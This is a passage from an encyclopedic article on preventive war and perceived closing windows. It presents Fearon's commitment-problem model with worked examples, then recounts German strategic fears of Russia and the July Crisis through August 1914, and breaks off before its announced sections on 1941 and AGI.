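# Perceived windows of opportunity and vulnerability before the wars of 1914 and 1941, and the comparison with AGI

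## Closing windows and the reasoning they produce

In the study of war, a closing window is a period of relative strength that a government expects to end. Leaders who believe they are in one may decide to fight now because they expect worse odds later. Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. The political scientist Jack Levy observes in *Preventive War* that historians have found similar thinking behind wars across nearly three thousand years.

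Two decisions by great powers in the twentieth century illustrate this reasoning. German military leaders in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they might lose a war on two fronts against Russia and its ally France. Japanese leaders in 1941 worried about shortages of raw materials, especially oil, and about an American economy that Japan could not match. Germany went to war in August 1914, and Japan attacked the United States in December 1941. Since the 2010s, some writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, have applied the same reasoning to states that expect a rival to develop AGI first.

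### Windows, prevention and preemption

A *window of opportunity* is a period in which a state has a military advantage that it expects to lose. Japan had one against Russia in 1904, because the trans-Siberian railway would soon let Russia bring far more force to East Asia. Levy counts Japanese concern about the railway among the reasons Japan attacked that year. A *window of vulnerability* is a coming period in which a state expects to be exposed to a stronger rival. Israeli leaders, who already thought another war with Egypt inevitable, foresaw one in 1955 when Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt. Often the two terms describe earlier and later stages of the same decline.

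The term "window of opportunity" is used in different ways. *パワー・シフト理論* ("Power Shift Theory"), a Japanese-language chapter, applies it to a rising state, which may use its new strength to expand. The narrower meaning, an advantage about to disappear, is the one that fits 1914 and 1941.

*Preventive war* is war begun to avoid facing a stronger rival later. *Preemptive war* is war begun because a government thinks an enemy attack is imminent. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* applies the distinction to single strikes as well as full wars. It classes Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor as preventive, since Iraq had no bomb yet, and Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt's airfields as preemptive. In Levy's account, a government that preempts would rather have no war but sees no choice, whereas a government that acts preventively wants war soon, to escape a worse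 one later.

The line between preventive and preemptive war can blur in a crisis. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, also counts a mobilisation as preemptive if a government orders it to get ahead of the enemy and it then leads to war. A government may have both motives at once if it has been declining for years and sees a chance to gain a few days' head start. Levy considers that combination particularly destabilising.

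Preventive war rests on what may be called *now-or-never reasoning*, the belief that war is better today than later because the chance of success is falling. Most discussions describe a strong state facing a weaker one that is catching up, but in 1941 Japan was already much weaker than the United States. Some scholars, including Levy, still count an attack by the weaker state as preventive if that state expects to become weaker still. Levy holds that any state in decline relative to a particular adversary can act preventively, and he treats Japan in 1941 as an important exception to the rule that weaker states seldom do. Everything that follows about Japan depends on accepting this wider use of the term.

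Scholars also disagree about how much of a war the preventive motive must explain before the war counts as preventive. Vasquez points out in *Was the first world war a preventive war?* that for some, it is enough that the motive existed anywhere in the state that started the war. Levy reserves the term for wars in which the motive was the primary cause. He knows of no case in which it was sufficient by itself, and he generally prefers to speak of a preventive motive, as one cause among several, rather than of preventive wars as a type.

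### Why the two sides cannot strike a bargain

War destroys lives and wealth, and the two sides could in principle avoid that destruction by agreeing beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, explains preventive war as a case where such a bargain exists but one side cannot make a believable promise to keep it. Most later work on preventive war builds on this explanation.

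Suppose that two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as a disputed province or influence over a region. Both discount the future, valuing a gain in the next period at 0.9 of the same gain today, so receiving 1 in every period forever is worth 10 today. The *rising state*, whose relative power is expected to grow, has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now, and the *declining state* has a 60 per cent chance. The winner takes everything from then on, and the war does damage worth 2 to each side.

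War now is worth 4 to the declining state (6 minus 2) and 2 to the rising state (4 minus 2). A permanent 60–40 split would give them 6 and 4 respectively, so both would do better by agreeing to it.

If the rising state's chance of victory then goes up to 70 per cent, war is worth 7 minus 2, or 5, to it, while keeping its word is worth only 4. It will want new terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The declining state can work this out before it signs anything. The *commitment problem* is that the rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future strength, so a bargain that both states would prefer to war can fail.

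Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even when the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly and agree exactly on who is stronger. On his analysis, it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. Levy lists more fears, including a later war on worse terms as well as a loss of bargaining power. It can be hard to tell which of these a historical leader had, since people who dread a rival's future demands tend to talk about its future armies.

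Fearon points out two ways the problem could in principle go away. First, if the declining state could bind itself to fight later rather than give ground, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to attack now. But that threat, like the rising state's promise, is hard to believe because the state making it will later do better by breaking it. When the time comes, the declining state will lose less by giving way than by fighting. Second, the rising state could hand over or limit the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which removed part of their reason to attack it.

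### The condition for attack

Fearon also worked out how large a decline has to be before attack pays. The result needs four quantities:

- p1, the rising state's chance of winning a war now
- p2, its chance of winning later, once its power has grown
- c, the declining state's cost of war, in units of one period's stake
- d, the weight given to the next period, between 0 and 1

An endless flow of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − d) today. The declining state wins a war now with probability 1 − p1, so fighting now is worth

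(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

To find what waiting is worth, start from the later period and work back. By then the rising state has its full strength, and in Fearon's set-up it also makes the demands. It will ask for as much as it can get without provoking a war, which leaves the declining state with exactly what war would bring it at that point:

(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c.

Today the rising state is still weak and wants to avoid an attack. The most it can offer is the whole of the present period's stake, which is worth 1. Anything beyond that would be a promise about the future, and such promises are worthless. So the best that peace can be worth to the declining state is

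1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c].

The declining state attacks if war now is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives

1 − p1 − c(1 − d) > 1 − d × p2 − d × c(1 − d),

and after cancelling and collecting terms,

**d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)².**

The left side is the shift in power, with the future discounted. The right side is the cost of war, much reduced because waiting does not spare the declining state that cost. The rising state knows that its rival dreads a war and later extracts an equal amount in concessions. Waiting only delays the loss by one period, so it saves just c(1 − d). The other factor of 1 − d spreads that saving over all the periods to come.

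With the earlier numbers, d = 0.9, p1 = 0.4 and c = 2, the right side is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. If p2 is 0.7, the left side is 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23, more than ten times as large, so the declining state attacks. War is worth 4 to that state, while peace is worth at most 1.9, the value of getting the whole stake today and a tenth of it in every later period.

If p2 is only 0.45, the left side is 0.405 − 0.400 = 0.005, which is less than 0.02, and peace holds. War is still worth 4, but peace can now be worth as much as 4.15. The rising state can keep 15 per cent of the stake in the first period and its rival will still have no reason to fight.

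The declining state is losing ground in both examples, so decline alone is not enough to cause an attack. With these numbers, the tipping point is a p2 of about 0.47.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 as before, but in six steps of five points each. The same test applies at every step, with the current odds as p1 and the next period's odds as p2. The left side never exceeds 0.005, so the declining state never attacks. It ends up with the same tenth of the stake that it would have fought to avoid if the change had come all at once. But it first collects large shares that a sudden shift would leave no time for, 85 per cent in the first period and still 60 per cent in the sixth. Discounted to the present, those six shares are worth about 3.5, and the tenth that it keeps in every later period adds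 about 0.5. Together they match the 4 that a war would have brought it.

Levy gives further reasons, outside the algebra, to worry about speed. A fast shift leaves the declining state less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms. Its leaders, unsure how far the rival will rise, may also judge by how fast it is rising. Levy points to sudden increases in strength, such as the completion of a railway or an army reform, which come closest to the single jump from p1 to p2.

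Van Evera argues that how much a change in armies shifts the odds depends on how easy conquest is, or how easy leaders believe it to be. When attackers have the advantage, a small change in the ratio of forces makes a large difference to who can overrun whom, so windows of opportunity and vulnerability open wider. The same change hardly affects p2 when defenders have the advantage.

The formula also applies to a declining state that is already weaker and would probably lose even now. If p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.75, the left side is 0.675 − 0.600 = 0.075, still well above 0.02. The state attacks with a 40% chance of winning because it expects only a 25% chance later. But if p1 is 0.9, no value of p2 satisfies the condition, since the declining state has almost nothing left to lose by waiting. This agrees with Levy's explanation that weaker states seldom act preventively because the motive is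 stronger when the chance of winning now is better.

In this model, a government that cares a great deal about the future is more likely to attack, because the losses it wants to avoid lie in the future. With d at 0.5 instead of 0.9, even the rise from 0.4 to 0.7 leaves the left side negative. Levy cites the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that politicians are not normally inclined to gamble now for a speculative gain in the distant future. If Brodie was right, short time horizons have probably kept some windows from ending in war.

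The formula becomes hard to believe at the other extreme, because as d approaches 1 the right side approaches zero and even the slightest decline would justify war. This happens because the formula treats the cost of war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial next to an endless future. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the stake in every later period. A very patient state then gains by attacking if the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction that survives the war, is greater than the fraction destroyed. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the rival's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 still leads to war and a rise to 0.45 still does not, but even a very patient state would now accept a wide range of declines without attacking. Powell's version seems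 the better guide to a long and ruinous war, and a nuclear war could destroy most of what the two sides are fighting over.

Powell also shows that the mechanism applies to more than preventive war. A bargain breaks down whenever power shifts in one period by more than the surplus the two sides would save by not fighting. This includes preemption, because if striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which has the same effect as a sudden fall in its own power.

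### What the model takes for granted

Fearon assumes that the winner of a war gets its way in every later period, but real victories can be much less final. Levy notes that if the target of a preventive strike can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. An attacker that can only set its rival back, not conquer it, therefore has a weaker case for war than the formula suggests, and has to hope that the rival will accept the result.

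In the model, both sides also know their current and future odds of winning. Historical leaders had only estimates, which often conflicted. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. The future odds, p2, are even harder to estimate because they depend on future budgets, harvests, alliances and governments, and a general staff can imagine some scenarios in which its side does not decline.

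This is why the word "perceived" matters. Van Evera's 2018 course notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, describe windows as often perceived but rarely real, and his *Causes of War* blames such misperceptions for many modern wars. Bismarck, the German chancellor until 1890, compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. The formula can show that an attack followed logically from what a government believed. Historians need the archives to judge whether the government had good grounds for that belief, and whether its leaders reasoned this way at all.

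A belief in a closing window can do damage well before anyone orders an attack. Van Evera's notes describe a declining state that takes more risks in a crisis, because it thinks a war now "would not be such a bad thing", and that hurries its diplomacy to resolve disputes before its power wanes. Hurried talks leave less time to find a settlement and less time for other governments to make clear what they would fight for.

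Finally, each state in the model is a single decision-maker. Fearon assumes that states are neutral towards risk, so they value an even chance of 10 or nothing at exactly 5. Levy cites evidence from psychology that people facing losses tend to take gambles they would otherwise refuse, which would make attack more likely than the formula implies. Governments also contain factions. Powell works through a case in which the faction in power chooses between war and a settlement, and is more likely to keep office after a victory than after a compromise. If that difference is large enough, the faction may reject terms that would leave the country as a whole better off, because it prefers a bigger share of a country made poorer by war to a smaller share of one at peace.

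## Germany's fear of Russia, from 1905 to August 1914

Russia lost its war against Japan in 1905, and for several years it could not have fought another great power. Revolution broke out, a run of poor harvests cut the government's revenue, and the army had to send several infantry divisions into the interior to contain peasant unrest. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, judges that Germany and its ally Austria-Hungary were unusually secure between 1904 and 1908. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the German General Staff, called for a preventive war in 1905, but the government did not start one, and he left office soon afterwards.

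Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908. Russia protested but gave way in 1909 because its army was in no condition to fight. The humiliation pushed Russian leaders to rearm, and better harvests from 1909 gave them the money. Germany had supported Austria-Hungary throughout, so its success in the crisis helped create the Russian army it later feared.

The first large step was a reorganisation in 1910 that let the Russian army pass more quickly from peacetime to wartime strength. The same reform moved troops away from the German border, and Russia's war plan of that year was cautious and defensive, but officers in Berlin and Vienna paid more attention to the faster mobilisation. In 1912 Russia adopted a much more aggressive plan to invade both Germany and Austria-Hungary immediately.

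### Why railways in Poland threatened the German war plan

Germany lay between Russia and France, which had been allies since the early 1890s, and its generals expected to fight both at once. In December 1905 Schlieffen wrote a memorandum for his successor on how to do it. The German army would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, go round the French border fortresses and destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilising. It would then turn east against Russia. Oliver Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), in the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, explains that geography seemed to allow a quick victory only in France. Schlieffen never worked out the campaign against Russia, and his timetable assumed that Russia would be as weak as it was in 1905, after defeat and revolution.

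Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the field marshal of the same name who had beaten France in 1870, took over the General Staff in 1906. He kept Schlieffen's basic idea but left the Netherlands out of the invasion, so that Germany could keep trading through a neutral country if Britain blockaded its ports. In 1914 seven of Germany's eight armies went west, and one stayed to hold East Prussia. That was a tolerable risk as long as Russia mobilized slowly. Russian Poland reached to within about 300 kilometres of Berlin, but few railways crossed it, and Russian reservists had to travel enormous distances.

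In December 1913 Russia and France agreed on a large programme of railway building in Poland. Stevenson reports that by 1917–18 the new lines would have carried mobilised Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. A deployment that had taken thirty days, for example, could take about twenty-three. The Germans could not speed up their attack on France by a week to match, because their infantry had to cross Belgium and northern France on foot. Large Russian forces would therefore reach eastern Germany while most of the German army was still fighting near Paris.

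The General Staff had a second plan, which sent the main army east, until Moltke cancelled it in 1913. From then on Germany had no plan for fighting Russia without attacking France first, even if the quarrel did not involve France. The narrower route through Belgium also required Germany to seize the fortress of Liège in the first days of the war, and a Belgian army law of 1913 was due to strengthen the garrison there. According to Stein, the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much chance of winning.

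### The meeting of 8 December 1912

The First Balkan War began in October 1912, when Serbia and three other Balkan states attacked the Ottoman Empire. The Balkan Wars nearly doubled Serbia's territory and raised its population from 3 million to 4.5 million. Many Serbs lived under Austrian and Hungarian rule, and Serbian nationalists wanted to unite them with Serbia. In the autumn of 1912, Russia, which supported Serbia, kept its oldest class of conscripts in uniform instead of sending them home, which added 350,000 men to its standing army.

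In early December 1912 Lord Haldane, a British minister, told the German ambassador in London that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Kaiser Wilhelm II read the ambassador's report on 8 December and summoned Moltke and three admirals to the palace. One of the admirals, Müller, who headed the Kaiser's naval cabinet, described the meeting in his diary (Müller, 1912, *The "War Council" (December 1912)*). By his account, the Kaiser argued that Austria-Hungary must deal firmly with the Serbs, and that war would be unavoidable for Germany if Russia supported them. Moltke called war inevitable, "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval building programme, asked for a delay of a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, while the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's enemies could afford to arm faster.

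In the 1960s the historian Fritz Fischer made this meeting part of his case that Germany had planned the war. He argued that the men there decided on war but postponed it until the summer of 1914, when the navy would have finished widening the Kiel Canal for its largest battleships. The dates fit this account well, and the Kaiser did order a press campaign and new naval preparations. John Röhl, the historian who stayed closest to Fischer on this point, titled his own study of the meeting *Dress rehearsal in December*.

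Almost all historians have since dropped the claim that the meeting decided on war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who was responsible for foreign policy, wasn't there, and neither was anyone from the Foreign Office. Müller wrote that the discussion had "almost no results". He also noted that Moltke said war should come soon but did not propose an ultimatum to Russia or France that would start one. Bethmann Hollweg spent the rest of the Balkan crisis urging moderation on Austria-Hungary, which is hard to explain if Germany was waiting for a pretext. The government did enlarge the army in 1913, but it had been discussing the increase before the meeting. Moltke also wanted to stockpile supplies for a long war, but the War Ministry blocked him.

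The diary is still good evidence of what Moltke believed. It shows him using now-or-never reasoning in front of the Kaiser a year and a half before the war, with an argument about money as well as soldiers. Stevenson finds no conclusive proof that German leaders rearmed to provoke a general war, though he thinks they were considering it as an option from 1912 at the latest. Fischer's wider case is still disputed, and Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree in *New Light on 1914?* about how well his reading of the documents holds up.

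### The army laws of 1913 and Russia's Great Programme

Germany had given its navy priority for more than a decade. It switched to the army in the winter of 1911–12, after the fleet had proved useless for applying pressure in a crisis over Morocco. It passed one army law in 1912 and a much larger one in 1913, which added about 136,000 men to the peacetime army. Moltke and his subordinate Erich Ludendorff had wanted more than twice as many, but the War Ministry resisted, partly because its leaders thought a sudden influx of recruits would lower the army's quality.

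France answered in 1913 by lengthening military service from two years to three. Russia prepared the Great Programme, which was to increase its peacetime army by about 40 per cent, or nearly half a million men, and add a great deal of artillery by 1917. The extra troops alone would have equalled more than half of Germany's peacetime army. Russia's legislature gave the programme final approval on 7 July 1914, after the crisis that led to war had begun.

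Germany could not easily respond with another army law. Spending on battleships and then on the army had pushed the national finances into deficit, and the government had paid for the 1913 increase with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes to pass. Stevenson thinks that further rounds of spending would have been extremely difficult for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and less so for Russia, France and Britain. By 1914 German leaders therefore had some reason to disregard the option of matching a rival's growth, which the previous section's model also leaves out.

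For the moment, however, the 1913 laws favoured Germany. Moltke reported to Bethmann Hollweg in March 1914 that the German increase was largely in place, while the French one had temporarily weakened the French army. France had introduced a third year of service by calling up two classes of recruits at once, so two thirds of its soldiers were new conscripts. The army also lacked heavy artillery. France would overcome these weaknesses by about 1916, and the Russian railways and troops would be ready in 1917.

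### The spring of 1914

Some of this fear was public. In 1912 the retired general Friedrich von Bernhardi published *Germany and the Next War*, which presented the country's choice as "world power or decline". The German Defence League, which demanded a larger army, had 360,000 affiliated members. Stein thinks Bernhardi was not representative of the General Staff, though foreign readers often took him for its voice. In his account, the generals were growing fatalistic and expected a war they could not avoid, and Moltke in particular was full of doubts about the future.

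On 2 March 1914 the *Kölnische Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, printed a report from St Petersburg that Russia was not yet fit for war but would be ready to attack Germany by 1917. Many Russians took the article for an official signal. Their war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, had a St Petersburg paper reply that Russia wanted peace but was prepared for war, and in June the same paper announced that Russia was ready and that France must be ready too. The Kaiser wrote on a report of the June article that anyone who still doubted that Russia and France were working for an early war belonged in an asylum. Sukhomlinov presumably meant to deter Germany and encourage France, but Germans who already thought that time was short took his articles as confirmation.

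Moltke made his most explicit appeal on 20 May 1914, when he shared a car back to Berlin with the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, after a reception given by the Kaiser in Potsdam (LZT Thüringen). He told Jagow that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. Germany's enemies would then be so strong that he did not know how he could cope with them, but for now Germany was still more or less a match for them. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1969) quotes his conclusion that Germany must fight a preventive war "as long as we still have a reasonable chance in the struggle". Moltke asked Jagow to shape foreign policy towards that end.

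Jagow refused. By his own account, he said he would not bring about a preventive war, and he recalled Bismarck's remark that nobody can see the cards Providence holds. The conversation is known only from Jagow's papers, and he had an interest in showing that he had refused, but the views he attributes to Moltke agree with what Müller recorded in 1912.

The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was no readier for war. On 4 June he told the Bavarian ambassador that Russia was becoming more dangerous, but he rejected a preventive strike because it "would topple several thrones". A month later he made a decision that he knew could lead to war with Russia. His view of Russian strength had barely changed, so the closing window cannot explain the decision by itself. The murder in Sarajevo gave him a quarrel that Austria-Hungary could not stay out of, and a chance that Russia would back down.

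### How long a war did Moltke expect?

Stig Förster's *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995) treats the German General Staff's faith in a short war as a myth. Historians had long supposed that the generals of 1914 risked war because they believed it would be over quickly. According to 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025), this "short war illusion" became the consensus in the 1970s and 1980s, together with the idea of a cult of the offensive, which Van Evera used to explain the war.

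Moltke is his most striking example. In 1905, before he took office, he told the Kaiser that a war with France would be a long struggle between whole peoples, which no single battle could decide and which would exhaust Germany even if it won. Stein's evidence also suggests that Moltke thought a long war was possible. Moltke spared the Netherlands to keep a trade route open, which only made sense if the war might last long enough for a blockade to hurt. He also pressed for stocks of food and ammunition, but War Ministry officials turned him down because they assumed modern economies were so fragile that whichever side lost the first battles would give up.

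Moltke was also unsure of winning. When Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, met him in May 1914 and asked what he would do if the attack on France failed, Moltke said he would do what he could, and that the Germans were not superior to the French. He did not count on British neutrality either. Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial* quotes his complaint at the time that "our people" expected a declaration from Britain that it would stay out, which he said it would never give.

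Moltke foresaw a catastrophe but still pressed for war because he was certain that it would come anyway. If he was right, waiting would not spare Germany the destruction, and the only question left was whether to fight with a poor chance now or a worse one in 1917. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, describes officers who wanted to fight before war "ceased to be a viable option". Fearon's formula gives the cost of war little weight for a similar reason. But Moltke's argument depends entirely on his certainty that war was coming, and his figures for Russian troops and trains could not show that Russia would ever attack.

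German officers could favor the offensive without expecting a short war. Some, including Schlieffen, did expect one, but others wanted to attack hard at the start because they feared what a long war would do to the country. Bethmann Hollweg seems to have heard a more hopeful forecast than Conrad did. Jarausch writes that in July the General Staff promised Bethmann a good chance of winning a war against Russia and France.

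### The promise to Austria-Hungary, 28 June to 6 July

On 28 June 1914 in Sarajevo, a Bosnian Serb named Gavrilo Princip shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Princip and his companions had trained in Serbia, and the head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though the Serbian government had not approved it. Conrad demanded war on Serbia the next day. The German ambassador in Vienna advised calm. The Kaiser wrote in the margin of the ambassador's report that this was none of his business and that the Serbs must be dealt with soon.

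Austria-Hungary needed to know what its ally Germany would do if Russia came to Serbia's aid. Count Alexander Hoyos, an Austrian diplomat, reached Berlin on 5 July with a memorandum and a letter from Emperor Franz Joseph. Arthur Zimmermann was running the Foreign Office while Jagow was on his honeymoon. The day before he first saw Hoyos, Zimmermann had received two General Staff studies, one on the completion of the Russian railway network and the other on Russia's growing power.

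The Kaiser told the Austrian ambassador on 5 July that Austria-Hungary should not delay and could rely on Germany's full support, even if war with Russia followed. That afternoon he consulted the military men he could reach. The war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, advised in July that the army was ready, and Lambi reports in *Epilogue* that the General Staff and the War Ministry seemed to agree that the timing was good. One of the generals present on 5 July wrote in his diary that the prevailing opinion was that Austria should move against Serbia, "the sooner the better", and that Russia would not intervene. Falkenhayn wrote to Moltke, who was away taking a cure, that neither he nor the chancellor believed the Austrians were serious.

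On 6 July Bethmann Hollweg confirmed the promise, which historians call the "blank cheque". He told the ambassador that Austria-Hungary must judge for itself what to do about Serbia and that Germany would support it whatever it decided. Bethmann Hollweg removed the words "in all circumstances" from Zimmermann's draft of the written instruction, but the ambassador reported to Vienna that the chancellor wanted immediate action and thought the present moment better than a later one.

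### Riezler's diary and the reasons for the risk

The official documents do not explain why Bethmann Hollweg gave up the restraint he had shown in the Balkan Wars. The best evidence comes from the diary of Kurt Riezler, his 31-year-old assistant, who talked with him on the veranda of the chancellor's country house in the nights after the decision. The July entries have to be read with some care because they survive on loose sheets, unlike the rest of the diary, and some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote them afterwards.

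In the entries that Jarausch dates to 7 and 8 July, the chancellor says that Russia's military power is growing fast, that Germany's position will be untenable once Russia has finished its railways in Poland, and that Austria-Hungary is steadily weakening. He has heard that Britain and Russia are negotiating a naval agreement, which he sees as the last link in a chain around Germany. "The future belongs to Russia which grows and grows", he says, and he compares Russia to an increasingly terrifying nightmare. He knows that an attack on Serbia can lead to a world war.

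Germany also feared losing Austria-Hungary as an ally. Bethmann Hollweg thought that if Germany held Austria-Hungary back again, its leaders might turn to the Western powers and leave Germany alone. He also thought a crisis in the Balkans had one great advantage over a crisis about Morocco or a colony, because Austria-Hungary would have to fight from the first day and Germany would only be coming to its aid.

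Jarausch reconstructs Bethmann Hollweg's calculation as a ranking of three outcomes. Bethmann Hollweg preferred a localised war, in which Austria-Hungary would fight Serbia and the other great powers would stay out. It would restore Austria-Hungary's prestige and might divide Russia from France and Britain. A continental war against Russia and France was less desirable but acceptable, since the generals thought Germany could still win it. He wanted to avoid a world war, in which Germany would also have to fight Britain. Other historians think some German leaders preferred the continental war, in which case the talk of localisation was a cover.

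### The crisis as a test of Russia

Bethmann Hollweg's plan also served as a test. Annika Mombauer writes in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* that Germany's leaders saw the crisis as a golden opportunity to test the Entente, the grouping of France, Russia and Britain. The plan assumed that Russia was not yet ready for war, and the risk seemed worth taking however Russia responded. If Russia wanted peace, it would let Serbia take its punishment, and Germany would learn that it could live with Russia. If Russia fought anyway, three years before its army programme was complete, it must be so hostile that it would certainly have fought in 1917, and Germany was better off finding out in 1914, while it could still win.

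The test was weak because Russia could fail it without being hostile to Germany. Even a Russian government with no plan to attack anyone in 1917 might have refused to let Austria-Hungary crush Serbia, which Russia had backed for years. Bethmann Hollweg would therefore have learned very little from a Russian mobilisation about what Russia meant to do with its new army, and the mobilisation would also have started the war whose likelihood he was trying to judge.

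Jagow set out the official version on 18 July in a private letter to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, who thought the policy too dangerous. Jagow wrote that Russia was not yet ready to strike, and that France and Britain did not want war. In a few years Russia would be ready, and would then crush Germany with the number of its soldiers, its Baltic fleet and its strategic railways, while Germany's side grew weaker. The more firmly Austria-Hungary acted and Germany supported it, the more likely Russia was to keep quiet. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not run away if a fight came.

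Two months earlier, Jagow had refused Moltke's request for a war. He now repeated Moltke's forecast almost item by item, but used it to argue that Germany could take a risk. His letter also contains an unresolved contradiction. He expected Russia to stay out because it was too weak to fight, and he feared it because it would soon be strong. But if Russia knew it would be much stronger in 1917, it had good reason to wait, and Germany's firmness was making it harder for it to wait.

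### From the ultimatum to general war, 7 July to 4 August

To keep the war localised, Bethmann Hollweg wanted a quick blow against Serbia while Europe was still shocked by the murders, followed at once by friendly gestures towards the Entente. But Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to act. Its ministers met on 7 July and agreed, over the objections of the Hungarian prime minister István Tisza, to send Serbia demands that it would have to refuse. The foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, too, made a now-or-never argument, telling them that Austria-Hungary should act before its enemies grew stronger, because later it would be unable to.

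Soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and recalling them would have risked both damaging the crop and exposing the plan. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, was also due in St Petersburg from 21 to 23 July. Berchtold decided to wait until Poincaré had left, so that the French and Russian leaders could not plan a reply together in person. The Kaiser went on a cruise to Norway, and the German government pretended to know nothing. On 14 July Riezler wrote that the chancellor called the action a leap in the dark and a most serious duty.

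The Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum at six in the evening on 23 July, giving Serbia forty-eight hours to answer. On the same day Riezler noted that, if the plan went wrong, Bethmann Hollweg expected war to come through a hasty Russian mobilisation. Bethmann Hollweg thought Germany could then hardly go on talking, because it would have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. The slow decline that ended in 1917 had always been a motive for preventive war. Moltke's forty-day timetable now added a motive for preemptive war, which would take effect within hours of a Russian order. Levy considers this combination particularly destabilising.

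On 25 July Serbia accepted almost all of Austria-Hungary's demands, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations the same day. On 26 July Russia began its "period preparatory to war", a set of measures short of mobilisation that would make it faster, and German intelligence detected this. On 27 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, let Germany know that he could not stay out of a quarrel that was spreading from Austria-Hungary and Serbia to Russia. Bethmann Hollweg had counted on Grey to help contain the quarrel, as Grey had done in 1913.

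On 28 July the Kaiser, back from his cruise, read the Serbian reply and concluded that there was no longer any reason for war. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and then negotiate. Bethmann Hollweg passed the idea on but did not press it hard. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia that day and soon began shelling Belgrade.

News of a partial Russian mobilisation against Austria-Hungary reached Berlin on 29 July. In a memorandum to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg that day, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) blamed Serbia for years of tension and warned of a world war that would ruin the civilisation of almost all of Europe for decades. He wrote that Germany's position worsened every day that Russia and France prepared and it did not, so he wanted to know as soon as possible whether they were willing to fight. That evening Bethmann Hollweg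 offered to take no territory from France in Europe if Britain stayed neutral. The offer did not cover French colonies or promise to respect Belgium's neutrality, and British officials found it disgraceful.

When Lichnowsky warned that Britain would probably not stand aside, the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, finally put serious pressure on Vienna. In the night of 29 to 30 July he telegraphed that Germany would not let itself "be drawn lightly into a world conflagration", but Berchtold would not stop. On 30 July Bethmann Hollweg told the Prussian ministers that "we have lost control and the landslide has begun". Meanwhile Moltke undercut the chancellor's pressure on Vienna by telegraphing Conrad, without permission, to urge him to mobilise against Russia.

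The tsar ordered general mobilisation on the afternoon of 30 July, and Berlin had confirmation the next morning. This ended Bethmann Hollweg's argument with Moltke. It also helped Bethmann Hollweg present Russia as the aggressor, which he had insisted on for days because he needed the Social Democrats, the largest party in parliament, who would support only a defensive war. On 31 July Germany proclaimed a state of imminent danger of war and sent ultimatums to Russia and France.

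Germany mobilised on 1 August and declared war on Russia that evening. In the last hours of peace, a misleading telegram from Lichnowsky suggested that Britain might stay neutral if Germany left France alone. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the staff had prepared no such deployment since 1913. A second message from London soon corrected the telegram. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August, Germany declared war on France on 3 August, and on 4 August the army crossed into Belgium to take Liège. Britain declared war the same day, bringing about the outcome Bethmann Hollweg had ranked last, a world war.

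## Was 1914 a preventive war, and was the fear justified?

Few historians dispute that Moltke wanted to fight Russia before 1917. They disagree about whether the German government went to war for Moltke's reason, or gambled on a more limited aim and failed. Scholars like Levy reserve the term "preventive war" for cases in which the preventive motive was the primary cause, so for them, whether 1914 counts as one depends on the government's motive.

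The 2017 exchange that Jervis and colleagues published sets out the disagreement most clearly. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian by training, argues that Germany risked a general war but did not set out to cause one, and that its rivals took similar risks. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that German leaders wanted a general war from late June 1914 and manoeuvred the other powers into it. Both attribute Germany's fear to Russia's growth.

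### Two rankings of the outcomes

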